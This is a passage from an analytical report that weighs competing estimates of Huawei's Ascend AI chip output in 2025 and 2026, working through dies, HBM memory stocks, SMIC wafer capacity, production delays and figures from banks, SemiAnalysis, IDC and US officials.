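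Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could easily raise the share going to Ascend. Other Chinese phone companies, such as Oppo and Xiaomi, can still have their processors made at TSMC, so China does not depend on SMIC for phones. Huawei could make fewer phone processors and use the wafers for AI chips. It might not want to, because it would give up part of a profitable phone business for dies that it could not yet pair with memory.

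### The case against 200,000

Patel and colleagues called the reported figure of 200,000 Ascends "significantly off the mark" because of this supposed surplus of dies. They argued that a limit of 200,000 chips makes no sense if SMIC can make a million dies from a small fraction of its wafers.

Part of SemiAnalysis's argument concerns the wrong year. Kessler was talking about 2025, but the prospect of a million dies from a single-digit share of capacity was for early 2026. The difference matters because JP Morgan estimated that SMIC needs about six months to process an Ascend wafer and that packaging and assembly take another two, according to 3DTested. Chips finished in 2025 would then come from wafers started between May 2024 and April 2025, and SMIC only began to increase its production of Ascend dies in the third quarter of 2024.

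The bank also expected Chinese factories to supply Huawei with only 600,000 to 650,000 large dies in 2025, about a quarter of what Patel and colleagues expected from SMIC. That many dies would make 225,000 to 244,000 finished 910Cs at a 75 percent packaging yield. A figure of 200,000 is therefore defensible for chips with Chinese-made dies, but much too low for all the chips Huawei could finish in 2025, because the TSMC stock alone would support several times as many.

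### Thirteen million stacks of memory

Most of the stockpiled memory, unlike the dies, was bought legally. Samsung had failed to win much business supplying HBM to Western AI chip designers, so it sold to Chinese customers, who passed the memory on to Huawei. Patel and colleagues counted 11.4 million stacks that Samsung supplied directly, or 13 million including other suppliers and routes.

The Commerce Department announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. According to Patel and colleagues, 7 million of Samsung's stacks went to China between those dates. That is enough for 875,000 910Cs before packaging losses and 656,000 after. The second figure is almost exactly the number of 910Cs they expected Huawei to ship in all of 2025. Buyers also had plenty of warning. Dylan Patel told ChinaTalk that the government had signalled the ban for nine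 months, more than twice the time between Bloomberg's August report and the announcement.

SemiAnalysis has described the scope of the ban in two ways. According to its September article, the ban covers anything more advanced than HBM2E, an older generation of the memory. According to the firm's later *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), it also covers HBM2E. The later version better explains the stockpiling, because Epoch AI describes the Samsung stock as largely HBM2E, and Chinese buyers would have had little reason to hoard memory they could keep buying.

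Some memory still reached China after the ban. The controls applied to HBM sold on its own, but a finished chip containing HBM could go to China if its computing performance was low enough. SemiAnalysis alleged that CoAsia, Samsung's distributor, supplied HBM2E to Faraday, a chip design company, which had it packaged with a cheap 16 nm logic die. Chinese buyers could then remove the memory and reuse it. SemiAnalysis suspected that the packages used weak, low-temperature solder to make removal easy. As evidence of the trade, it cited a surge in CoAsia's revenue after the controls began, which is circumstantial. By September, Patel and colleagues believed that their disclosures had ended the trade, since CoAsia's revenue had returned to normal.

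Patel and colleagues calculated that the 13 million memory stacks were enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, without allowing for packaging losses. At a 75 percent packaging yield, the same stacks would make 1.2 million finished 910Cs. They also counted the stacks as if Huawei had used none for 910Bs.

The forecast for 2025 depends on losses. Patel and colleagues wrote that China could easily make more than 805,000 Ascends that year but would not, because it lacked the HBM. Without losses, the shipments of 2024 and 2025 would have used only about 8 or 9 million of the 13 million stacks, leaving Huawei enough memory for at least half a million more 910Cs. With losses, they used 10.5 to 11.8 million, which still leaves some unused. The stock runs out only if Huawei did not receive all of it. If Huawei received 80 percent, as Epoch AI assumes, it had 10.4 million stacks, and the two years of shipments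 would have used them all.

SemiAnalysis wrote in April that Huawei itself had stockpiled 13 million stacks, but in September it wrote that China had procured them. It is also unclear how much of the memory in chips from early 2024 came from the 13 million, since Samsung shipped most of its total at the end of that year. If those chips used memory bought earlier, some of the stock would have lasted into 2026 even with Huawei's share at 80 percent. The published figures are consistent with a memory shortage that began in late 2025, but they do not prove that memory limited output to 805,000.

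SemiAnalysis also estimates that Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 with unlimited memory. That figure is odd because SMIC's dies alone were supposed to be enough for almost 1.5 million. A packaging yield of just under 80 percent would explain the gap, but then the total would include none of the TSMC dies.

### The forecast for 2026

Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026. They assumed that the stock of foreign HBM would be gone and that no more would be smuggled in. At eight stacks each, 2 million stacks are enough for 250,000 910Cs, the bottom of their range. The top, 300,000, would take 2.4 million stacks, and packaging losses would reduce the lower figure to about 188,000. 3DTested puts CXMT's output at 2.2 million stacks and the number of packages at 250,000 to 400,000, but 400,000 packages would take 3.2 million stacks.

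SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had unlimited memory. After packaging losses, this would take 13.3 million good dies. If SMIC's capacity rose steadily from 45,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, it would process 630,000 wafers in the year, enough for about 50 million dies. SMIC would then have to give Ascend every wafer at a yield of 26 percent, or half of them at 53 percent. If Nikkei's figure of 20,000 wafers a month is right, Huawei could make only 2.9 million 910Cs, even with a yield of 40 percent and no wafers used for phone chips. The 5 million figure is therefore an upper limit that depends on generous assumptions about SMIC, not an estimate of what Huawei would have made without export controls.

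The conclusion that memory would limit HBM-based chips in 2026 is much more robust. Two million stacks would supply only 500,000 good dies. At a 20 percent yield, SMIC could make that many from 2,600 wafers a month, or 13 percent of Nikkei's figure. JP Morgan's low forecast for 2026, 800,000 to 850,000 dies, would also be enough. CXMT's memory would therefore run out first even though analysts' estimates can differ by a factor of two for SMIC's capacity and a factor of four for its die output.

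The forecast did not account for a change in Huawei's chips. Patel and colleagues considered slower types of memory, GDDR and LPDDR, but dismissed them as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale use. Epoch AI infers that Huawei probably designed the Ascend 950PR around memory of roughly this kind. The 950DT does use HBM, but it needs only four stacks, compared with eight for the 910C. The same 2 million stacks would therefore be enough for 500,000 950DTs, or 375,000 after packaging losses. The range of 250,000 to 300,000 is a forecast for 910Cs made with Chinese memory. Quoting it as Huawei's total output for 2026 leaves out every chip without HBM and assumes that Huawei is still making last year's 910C.

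### What SemiAnalysis changed in 2026

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues published new figures for CXMT's memory. The freely available part of their article gives no new Ascend total. They estimated that CXMT devoted only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and that this would rise to nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 55,000 by the end of 2027. They estimated the yield at 35 percent for making the memory dies and 70 percent for stacking and packaging them, or about 25 percent overall.

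These inputs can be compared with the earlier 2 million stacks if the memory die is assumed to be 110 mm². A wafer then holds about 580 dies and produces just under 18 working stacks of eight. Rising steadily from 5,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, CXMT would start 210,000 wafers in 2026, enough for about 3.7 million stacks. With a five-month delay before the memory reaches a finished chip, only about 111,000 wafers count towards the year, enough for 2 million stacks. SemiAnalysis's forecast of domestic memory for 2026 therefore seems to have changed little, though a different die size would change this result.

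SemiAnalysis became more pessimistic about CXMT's technology. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues thought CXMT would probably be able to make HBM3E, a fairly recent generation, in 2026. Nine months later, Wang and colleagues thought it was still struggling to supply the older HBM3 reliably, even in stacks of eight dies. CXMT also had a commercial reason to go slowly, because a worldwide memory shortage had made ordinary memory more profitable than its HBM. A wafer also yields more than three times as much ordinary memory as HBM. The prospectus for CXMT's stock market listing did not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expected the government to push the company towards HBM, and their forecast already included that pressure.

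In its later account, SemiAnalysis also dropped the assumption that foreign supply had stopped. It believed some Chinese companies were still obtaining HBM3 through foreign offices or partners in third countries, sometimes inside partly assembled modules from which the buyers recovered the memory. It gave no quantity, so this supply cannot be added to the forecast. But by that account, an estimate based on CXMT alone understates the HBM available to China.

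The other half of the September argument, that SMIC was no longer the bottleneck, is also in doubt. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, called SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. They were discussing fifteen companies and did not compare SMIC's capacity with memory supply, so this does not directly contradict a claim about Huawei's HBM-based chips. But an Ascend 950PR needs two logic dies whatever memory it uses. The more Huawei relies on chips without HBM, the more its output depends on SMIC's wafers and on how many of them its competitors get.

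## Huawei's reported plans and the banks' forecasts

SemiAnalysis based its September 2025 forecast on the supply of parts. That same month, people familiar with Huawei's plans gave Bloomberg a much higher number for 2026. Huawei planned to make as many as 1.6 million Ascend dies that year, after up to 1 million in 2025, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, which carries the Bloomberg report. The plan included 600,000 910Cs, about double the 2025 number, and 100,000 of a newer chip due in late 2026.

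Huawei's reported plans are targets for what it hopes to make if its suppliers deliver and its yields hold up, whereas analysts' forecasts allow for the chance that they don't. Huawei knows its own yields and stocks, which outsiders have to guess, but companies also use targets to book capacity and reassure customers. Bloomberg's sources called SMIC's yields underwhelming and thought other reports were unrealistic in suggesting that China could triple its overall chip production in 2026.

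### How many chips 1.6 million dies would make

A 910C takes two dies, and the sources described the newer chip as having four. The unit targets therefore use all 1.6 million dies (600,000 × 2 + 100,000 × 4), leaving none for packages that fail. Either the 1.6 million covers only dies that end up in working chips, or the unit targets don't account for packaging losses. The table below shows both readings, using Allen's packaging yield of 75 percent, along with some other ways to use the same dies.

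| Use of 1.6 million dies | Chips without packaging losses | Chips at 75% packaging yield |
|---|---|---|
| As planned: 910Cs and four-die chips | 700,000 | 525,000 |
| Only 910Cs | 800,000 | 600,000 |
| Only four-die chips | 400,000 | 300,000 |
| Only 910Bs, with one die each | 1.6 million | 1.2 million |

The plan is for 525,000 to 700,000 finished chips. Reading "1.6 million" as a number of chips overstates the plan by a factor of two or three. The four-die chip adds some uncertainty because Bloomberg linked it to the Ascend 950DT, which has only two logic dies by Epoch AI's count. The sources may have counted smaller dies with other functions, or Huawei may have changed the design.

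Huawei told customers it could sell them 200,000 910Cs by the end of 2025. It reserved about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly for state-linked projects. Those 300,000 chips need 600,000 dies. If the other 400,000 dies went into 910Bs, Huawei would finish 700,000 chips in 2025. With packaging losses, the 910Cs would use 800,000 dies and the rest would make about 150,000 910Bs, for a total of 450,000 chips.

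Both years' totals include dies that Huawei already had in inventory, so they are poor evidence of what SMIC can make. If all 2.9 million TSMC dies worked, and Huawei used about 680,000 in 2024 and 1 million in 2025, it would start 2026 with 1.2 million left, and SMIC would have to make only 400,000 of that year's 1.6 million. If 55 percent of the TSMC dies worked, none would be left and SMIC would have to make all 1.6 million. At a 20 percent yield, that takes 100,000 wafers, or about 8,300 a month. The totals also reflect Huawei's own yield assumptions, which the sources did not disclose.

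SemiAnalysis's forecast is higher than Huawei's plan, as reported by Bloomberg, in 2025 and lower in 2026. Converted into dies before packaging losses, the forecast is about 1.5 million for 2025 and 0.5 to 0.6 million for 2026, compared with 1 million and 1.6 million in the plan. Over both years, the forecast totals about 2 million and the plan 2.6 million, though the plan's total may count some inventory twice.

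Huawei's memory supply for 2026 depends on how much it used in 2025. At four HBM stacks per die, packaging 1 million dies in 2025 would use 4 million stacks. If Huawei had received 80 percent of the 13 million foreign stacks and used 2.7 million in 2024, it would have 3.7 million left at the start of 2026. CXMT's expected 2 million would bring the supply to 5.7 million. The plan needs about 5.2 million, counting four for each 950DT. The plan was therefore feasible, but only if Huawei used memory as slowly in 2025 as Bloomberg's figures imply.

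### What the banks counted

The banks' forecasts for 2025 use different units, which makes them look closer together than they are. The last column below converts each to a number of good 910B dies.

| Bank | Forecast for 2025 | Origin of the dies | Good 910B dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizuho, May 2025 | More than 700,000 units | Not specified | 0.7–1.4 million |
| Bernstein | 350,000 910Bs and 350,000 910Cs | Not specified | 1.05 million |
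| JP Morgan, around September 2025 | 600,000–650,000 dies of 700 mm² | Chinese factories | 0.63–0.68 million |
| Morgan Stanley | 7,000 wafers a month, 30% yield | SMIC | 2 million |

Saleem quotes Mizuho analyst Vijay Rakesh as putting the 910A, 910B and 910C together "potentially at 700k+ units in 2025E". In the headline, Saleem writes that Huawei will "likely" sell that many, while TechNode describes the units as shipments. Rakesh did not specify whether he meant production or sales. He also did not give the mix of models, which is needed to work out the number of dies.

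Bernstein did give a mix of chip models, which Epoch AI cites in the notes to its dataset of AI chip sales. The 700,000 chips in Bernstein's estimate need 1.05 million dies, almost the same as Bloomberg's total for the year. Epoch AI nevertheless preferred SemiAnalysis's higher count of 910Cs, because SemiAnalysis gives far more detail and the other estimates are public only through press reports.

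Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* relays JP Morgan's forecast from a post on X. The bank counted dies in "700 mm²-equivalents", which presumably means that it adjusted for area. The adjustment makes little difference for the 910B die, which is only 5 percent smaller than 700 mm², but a large difference for the 400 mm² dies of the Ascend 950. JP Morgan forecasts 800,000 to 850,000 equivalents for 2026, enough for 400,000 to 425,000 910Cs, at two dies each, before packaging losses. The same area of silicon would make 1.4 to 1.5 million of the smaller dies, enough for 700,000 to 744,000 Ascend 950s, also at two dies each, even if the smaller dies had no better yield. Tom's Hardware treats the bank's die count as close to the number of processors, which is true only for a chip with one die.

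At 78 dies per wafer, Morgan Stanley's inputs give three times as many Chinese-made dies as JP Morgan's forecast. Part of the gap may be due to timing, if SMIC reached the rate of 7,000 only late in the year.

These banks later forecast market shares and revenue instead of numbers of chips. In December 2025, Bernstein expected Huawei to have about half of China's AI chip market in 2026 and Nvidia to fall to 8 percent, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025). Huawei's share would rise if Nvidia sold less, even if Huawei made no more chips. In April 2026, Morgan Stanley's *China's AI Accelerators* forecast a $67 billion market by 2030. Converting that figure into a number of chips requires a price per chip, and prices have changed sharply.

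After 2025 ended, the research firm IDC found that Huawei had shipped about 812,000 AI chips that year, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Mizuho's and Bernstein's forecasts were both lower, Bernstein's by 14 percent at 700,000, while SemiAnalysis's figure of 805,000 is almost identical. The Reuters report does not describe IDC's method, so IDC and SemiAnalysis may share sources. If IDC is right and SemiAnalysis has the right mix of models, Huawei would have used at least 5.8 million HBM stacks in 2025, not 4 million. Including packaging losses, it would have used 7.8 million, leaving almost none of the foreign stock for the 2026 plan.

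### Eight months from wafer to chip

JP Morgan estimates that making the wafer takes six months and that packaging and assembly take another two. At that pace, a wafer started on 1 January becomes a usable Ascend around 1 September, and any Ascend delivered by the end of December 2026 comes from a wafer that SMIC started by the end of April.

Tom's Hardware contrasts these eight months with about three at TSMC, but the TSMC figure probably leaves out packaging. Its article on the bank's forecast gives 90 to 100 days for a TSMC 7 nm wafer and another 30 to 60 for advanced packaging, a total of four to just over five months. Epoch AI's assumption of five months for Huawei would therefore mean that China works at about TSMC's pace. Tom's Hardware attributes SMIC's slower cycle mainly to multipatterning, but TSMC's first 7 nm processes also used DUV machines and were faster. SMIC may have fewer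 of the better machines, or run them less efficiently.

A delay between starting and delivering wafers lowers annual output only when a factory is growing, because fewer wafers carry over from the previous year than are left unfinished in December. If monthly starts rise by g wafers every month and the delay is L months, each month's deliveries are g × L wafers below that month's starts, which adds up to 12 × g × L over a year.

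SMIC's expansion has been somewhat less regular. Suppose it started 20,000 advanced wafers a month throughout 2024, and monthly starts then rose in a straight line to each of the year-end capacities that Patel and colleagues gave: 45,000 in 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Deliveries in 2026 would come from wafers started between May 2025 and April 2026, about 293,000 of them in 2025 and 190,000 in 2026.

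| Year | December rate × 12 | Wafers started | Wafers delivered as chips | Reduction from starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 540,000 | 390,000 | 257,000 | 34% |
| 2026 | 720,000 | 630,000 | 483,000 | 23% |
| 2027 | 960,000 | 840,000 | 693,000 | 17% |

The annualised rate for December 2025 is more than twice the number of wafers that reached customers as chips that year. With a five-month delay, deliveries in 2026 would be 545,000 wafers, only 14 percent below starts.

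The delay between starting a wafer and finishing its chips reduces a year's output most on new production lines. If a line starts from nothing in January and grows steadily, only the wafers it starts in the first four months, one-ninth of the year's total, become chips by December. Huawei's new factories would therefore add very little to output in their first year, even if their capacity was large by the end of it.

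JP Morgan's figures also need this correction because, according to Tom's Hardware, they count dies once wafers have gone into production. If SMIC spreads its wafer starts evenly within each year, two-thirds of 2025's dies and one-third of 2026's reach customers in 2026. The total for 2026 is then 667,000 to 717,000 dies instead of 800,000 to 850,000, enough for 250,000 to 269,000 910Cs after packaging losses. SemiAnalysis forecast 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs for the same year, but based its forecast on a memory shortage. JP Morgan counts only Chinese-made dies, so any remaining TSMC dies would add to its total.

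### Cambricon and the other designers

In late 2025, Bloomberg reported that Cambricon aimed to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026. Up to 300,000 of those would be its advanced models, the Siyuan 590 and the newer 690, according to Tom's Hardware. The other 200,000 are presumably weaker chips. Epoch AI's summary table lists all 500,000 as 590s and 690s, which overstates the target for chips that compete with the Ascend by two-thirds.

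Cambricon, a listed company, publishes how many chips it makes, which gives a rare chance to check the forecasters' accuracy. It made 127,673 units in 2025 and sold 117,436. Epoch AI estimates that about 7,000 of those sold were small chips for devices outside data centres, which leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s. IDC's figure of about 116,000 is very close to the company's sales. According to Tom's Hardware, Goldman Sachs had expected Cambricon to make 142,000, which was 11 percent too high.

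JP Morgan expected SMIC to make only 25,000 to 30,000 large Cambricon chips in 2025, but the actual number was more than four times as high. The production delay cannot explain the error, because a growing company starts more chips in a year than it finishes. The forecast was close to the roughly 25,000 units that Cambricon made in 2024. This is only one bank's forecast for one company, but it is a reason to be careful with JP Morgan's low number for Huawei as well. For 2026, the bank forecast 300,000 to 350,000 large Cambricon chips, in line with the company's target for its advanced models.

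TrendForce doubted in December 2025 that Cambricon could expand so fast. Restrictions on foreign equipment and spare parts left SMIC little room to add capacity, and its switch to Chinese tools was making production less stable. The Siyuan 690 was still in testing, and large-scale production could slip to the second half of 2026. With an eight-month production cycle, wafers started after April would not be finished in 2026.

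These chips would need relatively few wafers, though. If an advanced Siyuan used one die about the size of the 910B's, 300,000 of them at a 20 percent yield would take about 19,000 wafers, or 1,600 a month. Even by Nikkei's estimate that China makes fewer than 20,000 such wafers a month, this is less than a tenth of the total. SMIC could supply them, but only by making fewer for another customer. If that customer were Huawei, Huawei would make about 112,000 fewer 910Cs.

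Huawei-only estimates leave out about half of the chips that Chinese companies sell. IDC counted 1.65 million accelerator cards shipped by Chinese companies in 2025, including about 265,000 from Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and about 116,000 from Baidu's Kunlunxin. But a national total of Chinese-designed chips is larger than the number made on China's advanced production lines, because some chips do not use SMIC's most advanced wafers. According to Morgan Stanley, TSMC legally makes some of Iluvatar's chips, and MetaX uses an older 12 nm-class process.

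The total also depends on which chips count as AI chips. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy*, from April 2026, forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million "high-end" accelerators in 2026, an increase of 136 percent. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's total. DIGITIMES expects Huawei to have more than half of the market. If that share refers to the Chinese total, Huawei would ship more than 1.06 million chips, well above the 700,000 in the plan that Bloomberg reported.

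### The 2026 targets so far

Huawei has not published a chip count that would show whether it met its target. In September 2026 its rotating chairman, David Wang, announced that it had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes, systems that link many AI chips, to over 370 customers. He did not say how many chips each contained or break down the shipments, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If each held 384 chips, as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does, the total would be about 384,000. That total would cover more than one year and exclude chips sold in ordinary servers.

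Other news from the same month points to a shortage. Bloomberg reported that limited production capacity was keeping Huawei from meeting demand, and that the company had raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, citing tight component supplies. DeepSeek alone planned to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is more than the 100,000 units of its new chip that Huawei had planned to make in 2026, though the report gives no delivery dates. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) also reports that Huawei admitted it could not keep up with demand. Huawei could still be meeting its production target if demand has grown faster than it planned.

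Around the end of September, Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in sales in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). This is little guide to Huawei's volume, because Nvidia's chief executive had said that Nvidia's share there was down to zero. The original target is also less informative now that Huawei has moved on from the 910C and reportedly aimed to make 750,000 950PRs in 2026.

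Cambricon's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 9.53 billion yuan, more than double the year before, according to 郑 (2026), in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元*. Epoch AI calculated an average price of about 58,760 yuan for a Siyuan 590 in 2025. At that price, Cambricon sold about 162,000 chips in nine months, and its full-year revenue goal of 13.5 billion yuan would equal sales of 230,000. Selling the 300,000 advanced chips in its target would bring in 17.6 billion yuan, so Cambricon will almost certainly miss even that part of the target unless its prices have fallen by about a quarter. Some Chinese vendors had begun to cut prices by April, according to Morgan Stanley, but the 690 should cost more than the 590.

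Cambricon may have made many more chips than it sold. Its inventory rose from 4.9 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 11.7 billion in September, and its advance payments to suppliers quadrupled. The inventory includes raw materials, so its value cannot be converted into a number of finished chips. At a briefing on 26 October, investors asked the chairman, Chen Tianshi, about market talk that Cambricon would ship more than a million chips in 2027. He replied that the company had never communicated such a figure, and he gave no shipment data for the 690, as 可 (2026) reported in *明年芯片出货超100万颗？*.

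## Figures from the US government and in the Washington debate

The US government's estimate is the lowest of the widely quoted figures for 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on 12 June 2025 that Huawei's "production capacity" for Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000". He expected most or all of the chips to go to companies in China. He called the figure "our assessment" but did not explain how his department had reached it, and the department has not published a method.

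Kessler warned the subcommittee against drawing "a false sense of security" from the number, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, because China was investing heavily in making more and better AI chips and was catching up quickly. He also said he planned no immediate new restrictions on US chip sales to China.

Kessler's phrase "at or below" made 200,000 an upper limit, so the statement would also be true if Huawei could make only 120,000. Bloomberg Law soon dropped the qualifier, reporting that Huawei would be able to make "just 200,000" chips, and later writers treated that figure as the department's production forecast.

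### What Kessler may have counted

Several narrower counts would bring Kessler's figure closer to the others. The Commerce Department has confirmed none of them, so they are conjecture.

He may have meant only chips with Chinese-made dies. At Allen's packaging yield of 75 percent, 200,000 finished 910Cs require about 533,000 good dies. SMIC could make those from 2,800 wafers a month at a 20 percent yield, which is 14 percent of the 7 nm wafers that Allen thought it was processing in early 2025. That share is plausible because SMIC was still prioritising phone chips. JP Morgan's forecast for Chinese-made dies implies a similar total.

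Kessler may also have meant only the 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time. Huawei reportedly offered its customers 200,000 of those for 2025 and kept about 100,000 more for itself, while Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected 653,000. This reading would reconcile Kessler's figure with the number offered to customers, but not with the SemiAnalysis estimate. It also fits his words badly, because he referred to Ascend chips in general.

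Kessler can't have excluded every stockpiled part from his figure of 200,000 chips. SemiAnalysis projected that CXMT would make only 40,000 HBM stacks in 2025, according to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP). Those stacks would supply 5,000 910Cs. Nearly all of the 200,000 chips would have needed foreign memory, so even if Kessler left out the TSMC dies, he must still have counted the Korean HBM.

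Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), defended the figure in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. He had worked on similar comparisons in government in 2024 and early 2025, and thought the government probably had good reason for any number it published. Bloomberg had just reported that Huawei would double its output of 910Cs to 600,000 in 2026. McGuire inferred that Huawei was making 300,000 in 2025, which he said "validates Commerce's numbers of 200,000".

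That is generous to Commerce, because 300,000 is 50% higher than the maximum Kessler gave and leaves out the 910Bs. IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei AI chips for the year. If Kessler meant every Ascend chip that Huawei could finish, his figure was too low by a factor of four. If he meant only chips with SMIC dies, he may have been roughly right, but no public count separates those from the rest.

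### "A few million" in 2026

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, the most powerful AI chip the US had approved for export there. The next day Bloomberg reported that the decision took account of estimates that Huawei's capacity to make the 910C would rise to "a few million" in 2026. The officials' names and their estimation method are not public. Their figure for 2026 is at least ten times Kessler's for 2025.

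The supply of memory alone rules out two million finished 910Cs. They would need 16 million HBM stacks even if every package worked, which is more than the entire original stock of foreign HBM and CXMT's expected 2026 output combined.

"A few million" is not outlandish as an estimate of logic dies, though. Allen and SemiAnalysis both set aside the memory shortage and calculated upper limits of 3.6 million and over 5 million 910Cs a year. The White House may have used a similar estimate, in which "capacity" meant what the logic factories could supply. That is also a guess, but it would explain how officials in the same administration arrived at such different numbers.

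John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, disputed the assessment in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 December, but did not offer a production figure. White House officials had reportedly been impressed by Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend chips that performs as well as Nvidia's 72-chip NVL72. Moolenaar replied that Huawei needed more than five times as many chips to match Nvidia's system, and that a country's total computing power matters more than the performance of one system. He asked for a briefing on the underlying evidence by 15 January 2026.

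Moolenaar's evidence about production is weaker than his argument about total computing power. He wrote that Huawei's flagship chip apparently "was not made in China", because TechInsights had found TSMC dies and Korean memory in the 910C. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports more narrowly that "at least some" of the processors contained foreign components. TechInsights had examined multiple samples, which is enough to show that Huawei was using its stockpile but doesn't rule out that SMIC had also made dies.

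Moolenaar also cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to favour Huawei's orders. The report is good evidence of a national shortage, but such rationing gives Huawei's Ascend chips more of SMIC's capacity, so it is a reason to expect more chips from Huawei and fewer from its rivals. He also quoted a line from a SemiAnalysis article about China having only "silicon constraints". In the same article, SemiAnalysis warned that SMIC had the potential to "massively grow the capacity", depending on its access to memory, tools, servicing and chemicals.

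Kessler returned to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July 2026, but his prepared statement (Kessler 2026, in *FY27 BIS Budget*) has no new figure for Huawei. He asked for $301 million for enforcement instead of $122 million, because his investigators had more cases than they could handle. Legis1, which covers Congress, described the hearing as the first official confirmation that H200s had begun shipping to China. The Office of Rep. Young Kim (2026) reported that she had asked about Chinese companies getting US-designed chips through overseas subsidiaries.

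### CFR's median and high cases

A week after the H200 announcement, McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, compared Huawei's total computing power with Nvidia's. He multiplied the number of chips by the performance of each, using two sets of assumptions about Huawei's output:

| Year | Median case | High case | Huawei's computing power in the high case, as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
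| 2025 | 400,000 910Cs | 800,000 910Cs | About 5% |
| 2026 | 500,000 910Cs and 500,000 Ascend 950s | 1 million of each | 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million Ascend 950s | 4 million Ascend 950s | 2% |

McGuire set the median case for 2025 at what he took to be the high end of public estimates, assumed growth after that, and doubled these figures for the high case. He did not calculate the totals from wafers, yields or memory. In his projections, Huawei's output grows fivefold but Huawei still falls behind Nvidia, because he expected Nvidia to make more chips each year and to improve them faster.

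McGuire deliberately set the high case, 2 million Huawei chips in 2026, above what almost anyone expected. He wanted to know whether Huawei would still be far behind at that level, because if so, it would also be far behind at 1 million or 300,000. A forecaster tries to choose a number that is as likely to prove too low as too high, so anyone who quotes CFR as expecting 2 million chips misreads the estimate. McGuire himself thought that Huawei might not even reach the median case.

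IDC counted 812,000 chips for 2025, slightly more than the 800,000 in McGuire's high case and twice his median case. The high case still allowed for a little extra computing power, because McGuire assumed that every chip was a 910C, while Patel and colleagues' mix of 910Cs and 910Bs contains only as many dies as 729,000 910Cs, about 9 percent fewer. McGuire's median estimate of under 3 percent of Nvidia's computing power does not hold up, but his conclusion about 2025 does, because Huawei had only about 5 percent even in the high case.

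The assumptions for 2026 are more open to doubt. The million 910Cs in the high case would need 8 million HBM stacks, about four times as many as SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make. Even the median case would need 4 million stacks for its 910Cs. Huawei could get near either case's chip total only by using leftover foreign memory or by making mostly 950PRs, which probably don't use HBM.

McGuire and Moolenaar took Huawei's weaker new chips as a sign of manufacturing trouble. According to McGuire, the 950PR and 950DT have less processing power than the 910C, which could mean that SMIC was struggling to make good chips at scale. But Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank its dies to get more of them from each wafer, which would lower the performance of each chip but increase the number produced. This matters less for McGuire's main argument, because he compares total computing power.

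In the ChinaTalk interview he had made the same argument in terms of wafers. He calculated that Huawei would need about 200 million chips to match Nvidia in 2027. Assuming a 30 percent die yield and a 75 percent packaging yield, he estimated that this would take 11 million wafers, compared with 17 million a year for all of TSMC. That figure is correct if each chip has one die the size of the 910B's, but chips with two would take 22 million wafers. He also assumed that Nvidia's best chip would be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's, whereas his December article put the gap at 17 times, which would cut the requirement by about a third. With either correction, Huawei would still need far more wafers than SMIC's advanced lines process, which is well under a million a year.

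### SemiAnalysis's forecast as others cite it

McGuire believed 400,000 was at the high end for 2025 partly because of what he took SemiAnalysis to have forecast. He wrote that the firm thought Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of HBM. But in their September article, Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 finished chips for 2025 and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026. The article also gives a figure close to 1.5 million, but it is the number of chips that SMIC's dies would be enough for, not the number of dies.

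If McGuire took his figures from that article, he moved a 2026 forecast back by a year and counted chips as dies. He may have used another SemiAnalysis source, but it would have to contain much the same numbers and explanation. His description of 800,000 chips as "double the highest public estimates" is wrong in any case, because SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier, and Mizuho and Bernstein had both forecast about 700,000.

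Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* understates the same 805,000 estimate in another way. It describes the figure as the number of 910Cs that Huawei has the foundry capacity to make each year, and adds that a shortage of HBM keeps Huawei from reaching it. Patel and colleagues' figure covers all kinds of Ascends and already allows for the shortage. A reader of the shorter article would conclude that Huawei was going to make fewer than 805,000, but could not tell how many fewer.

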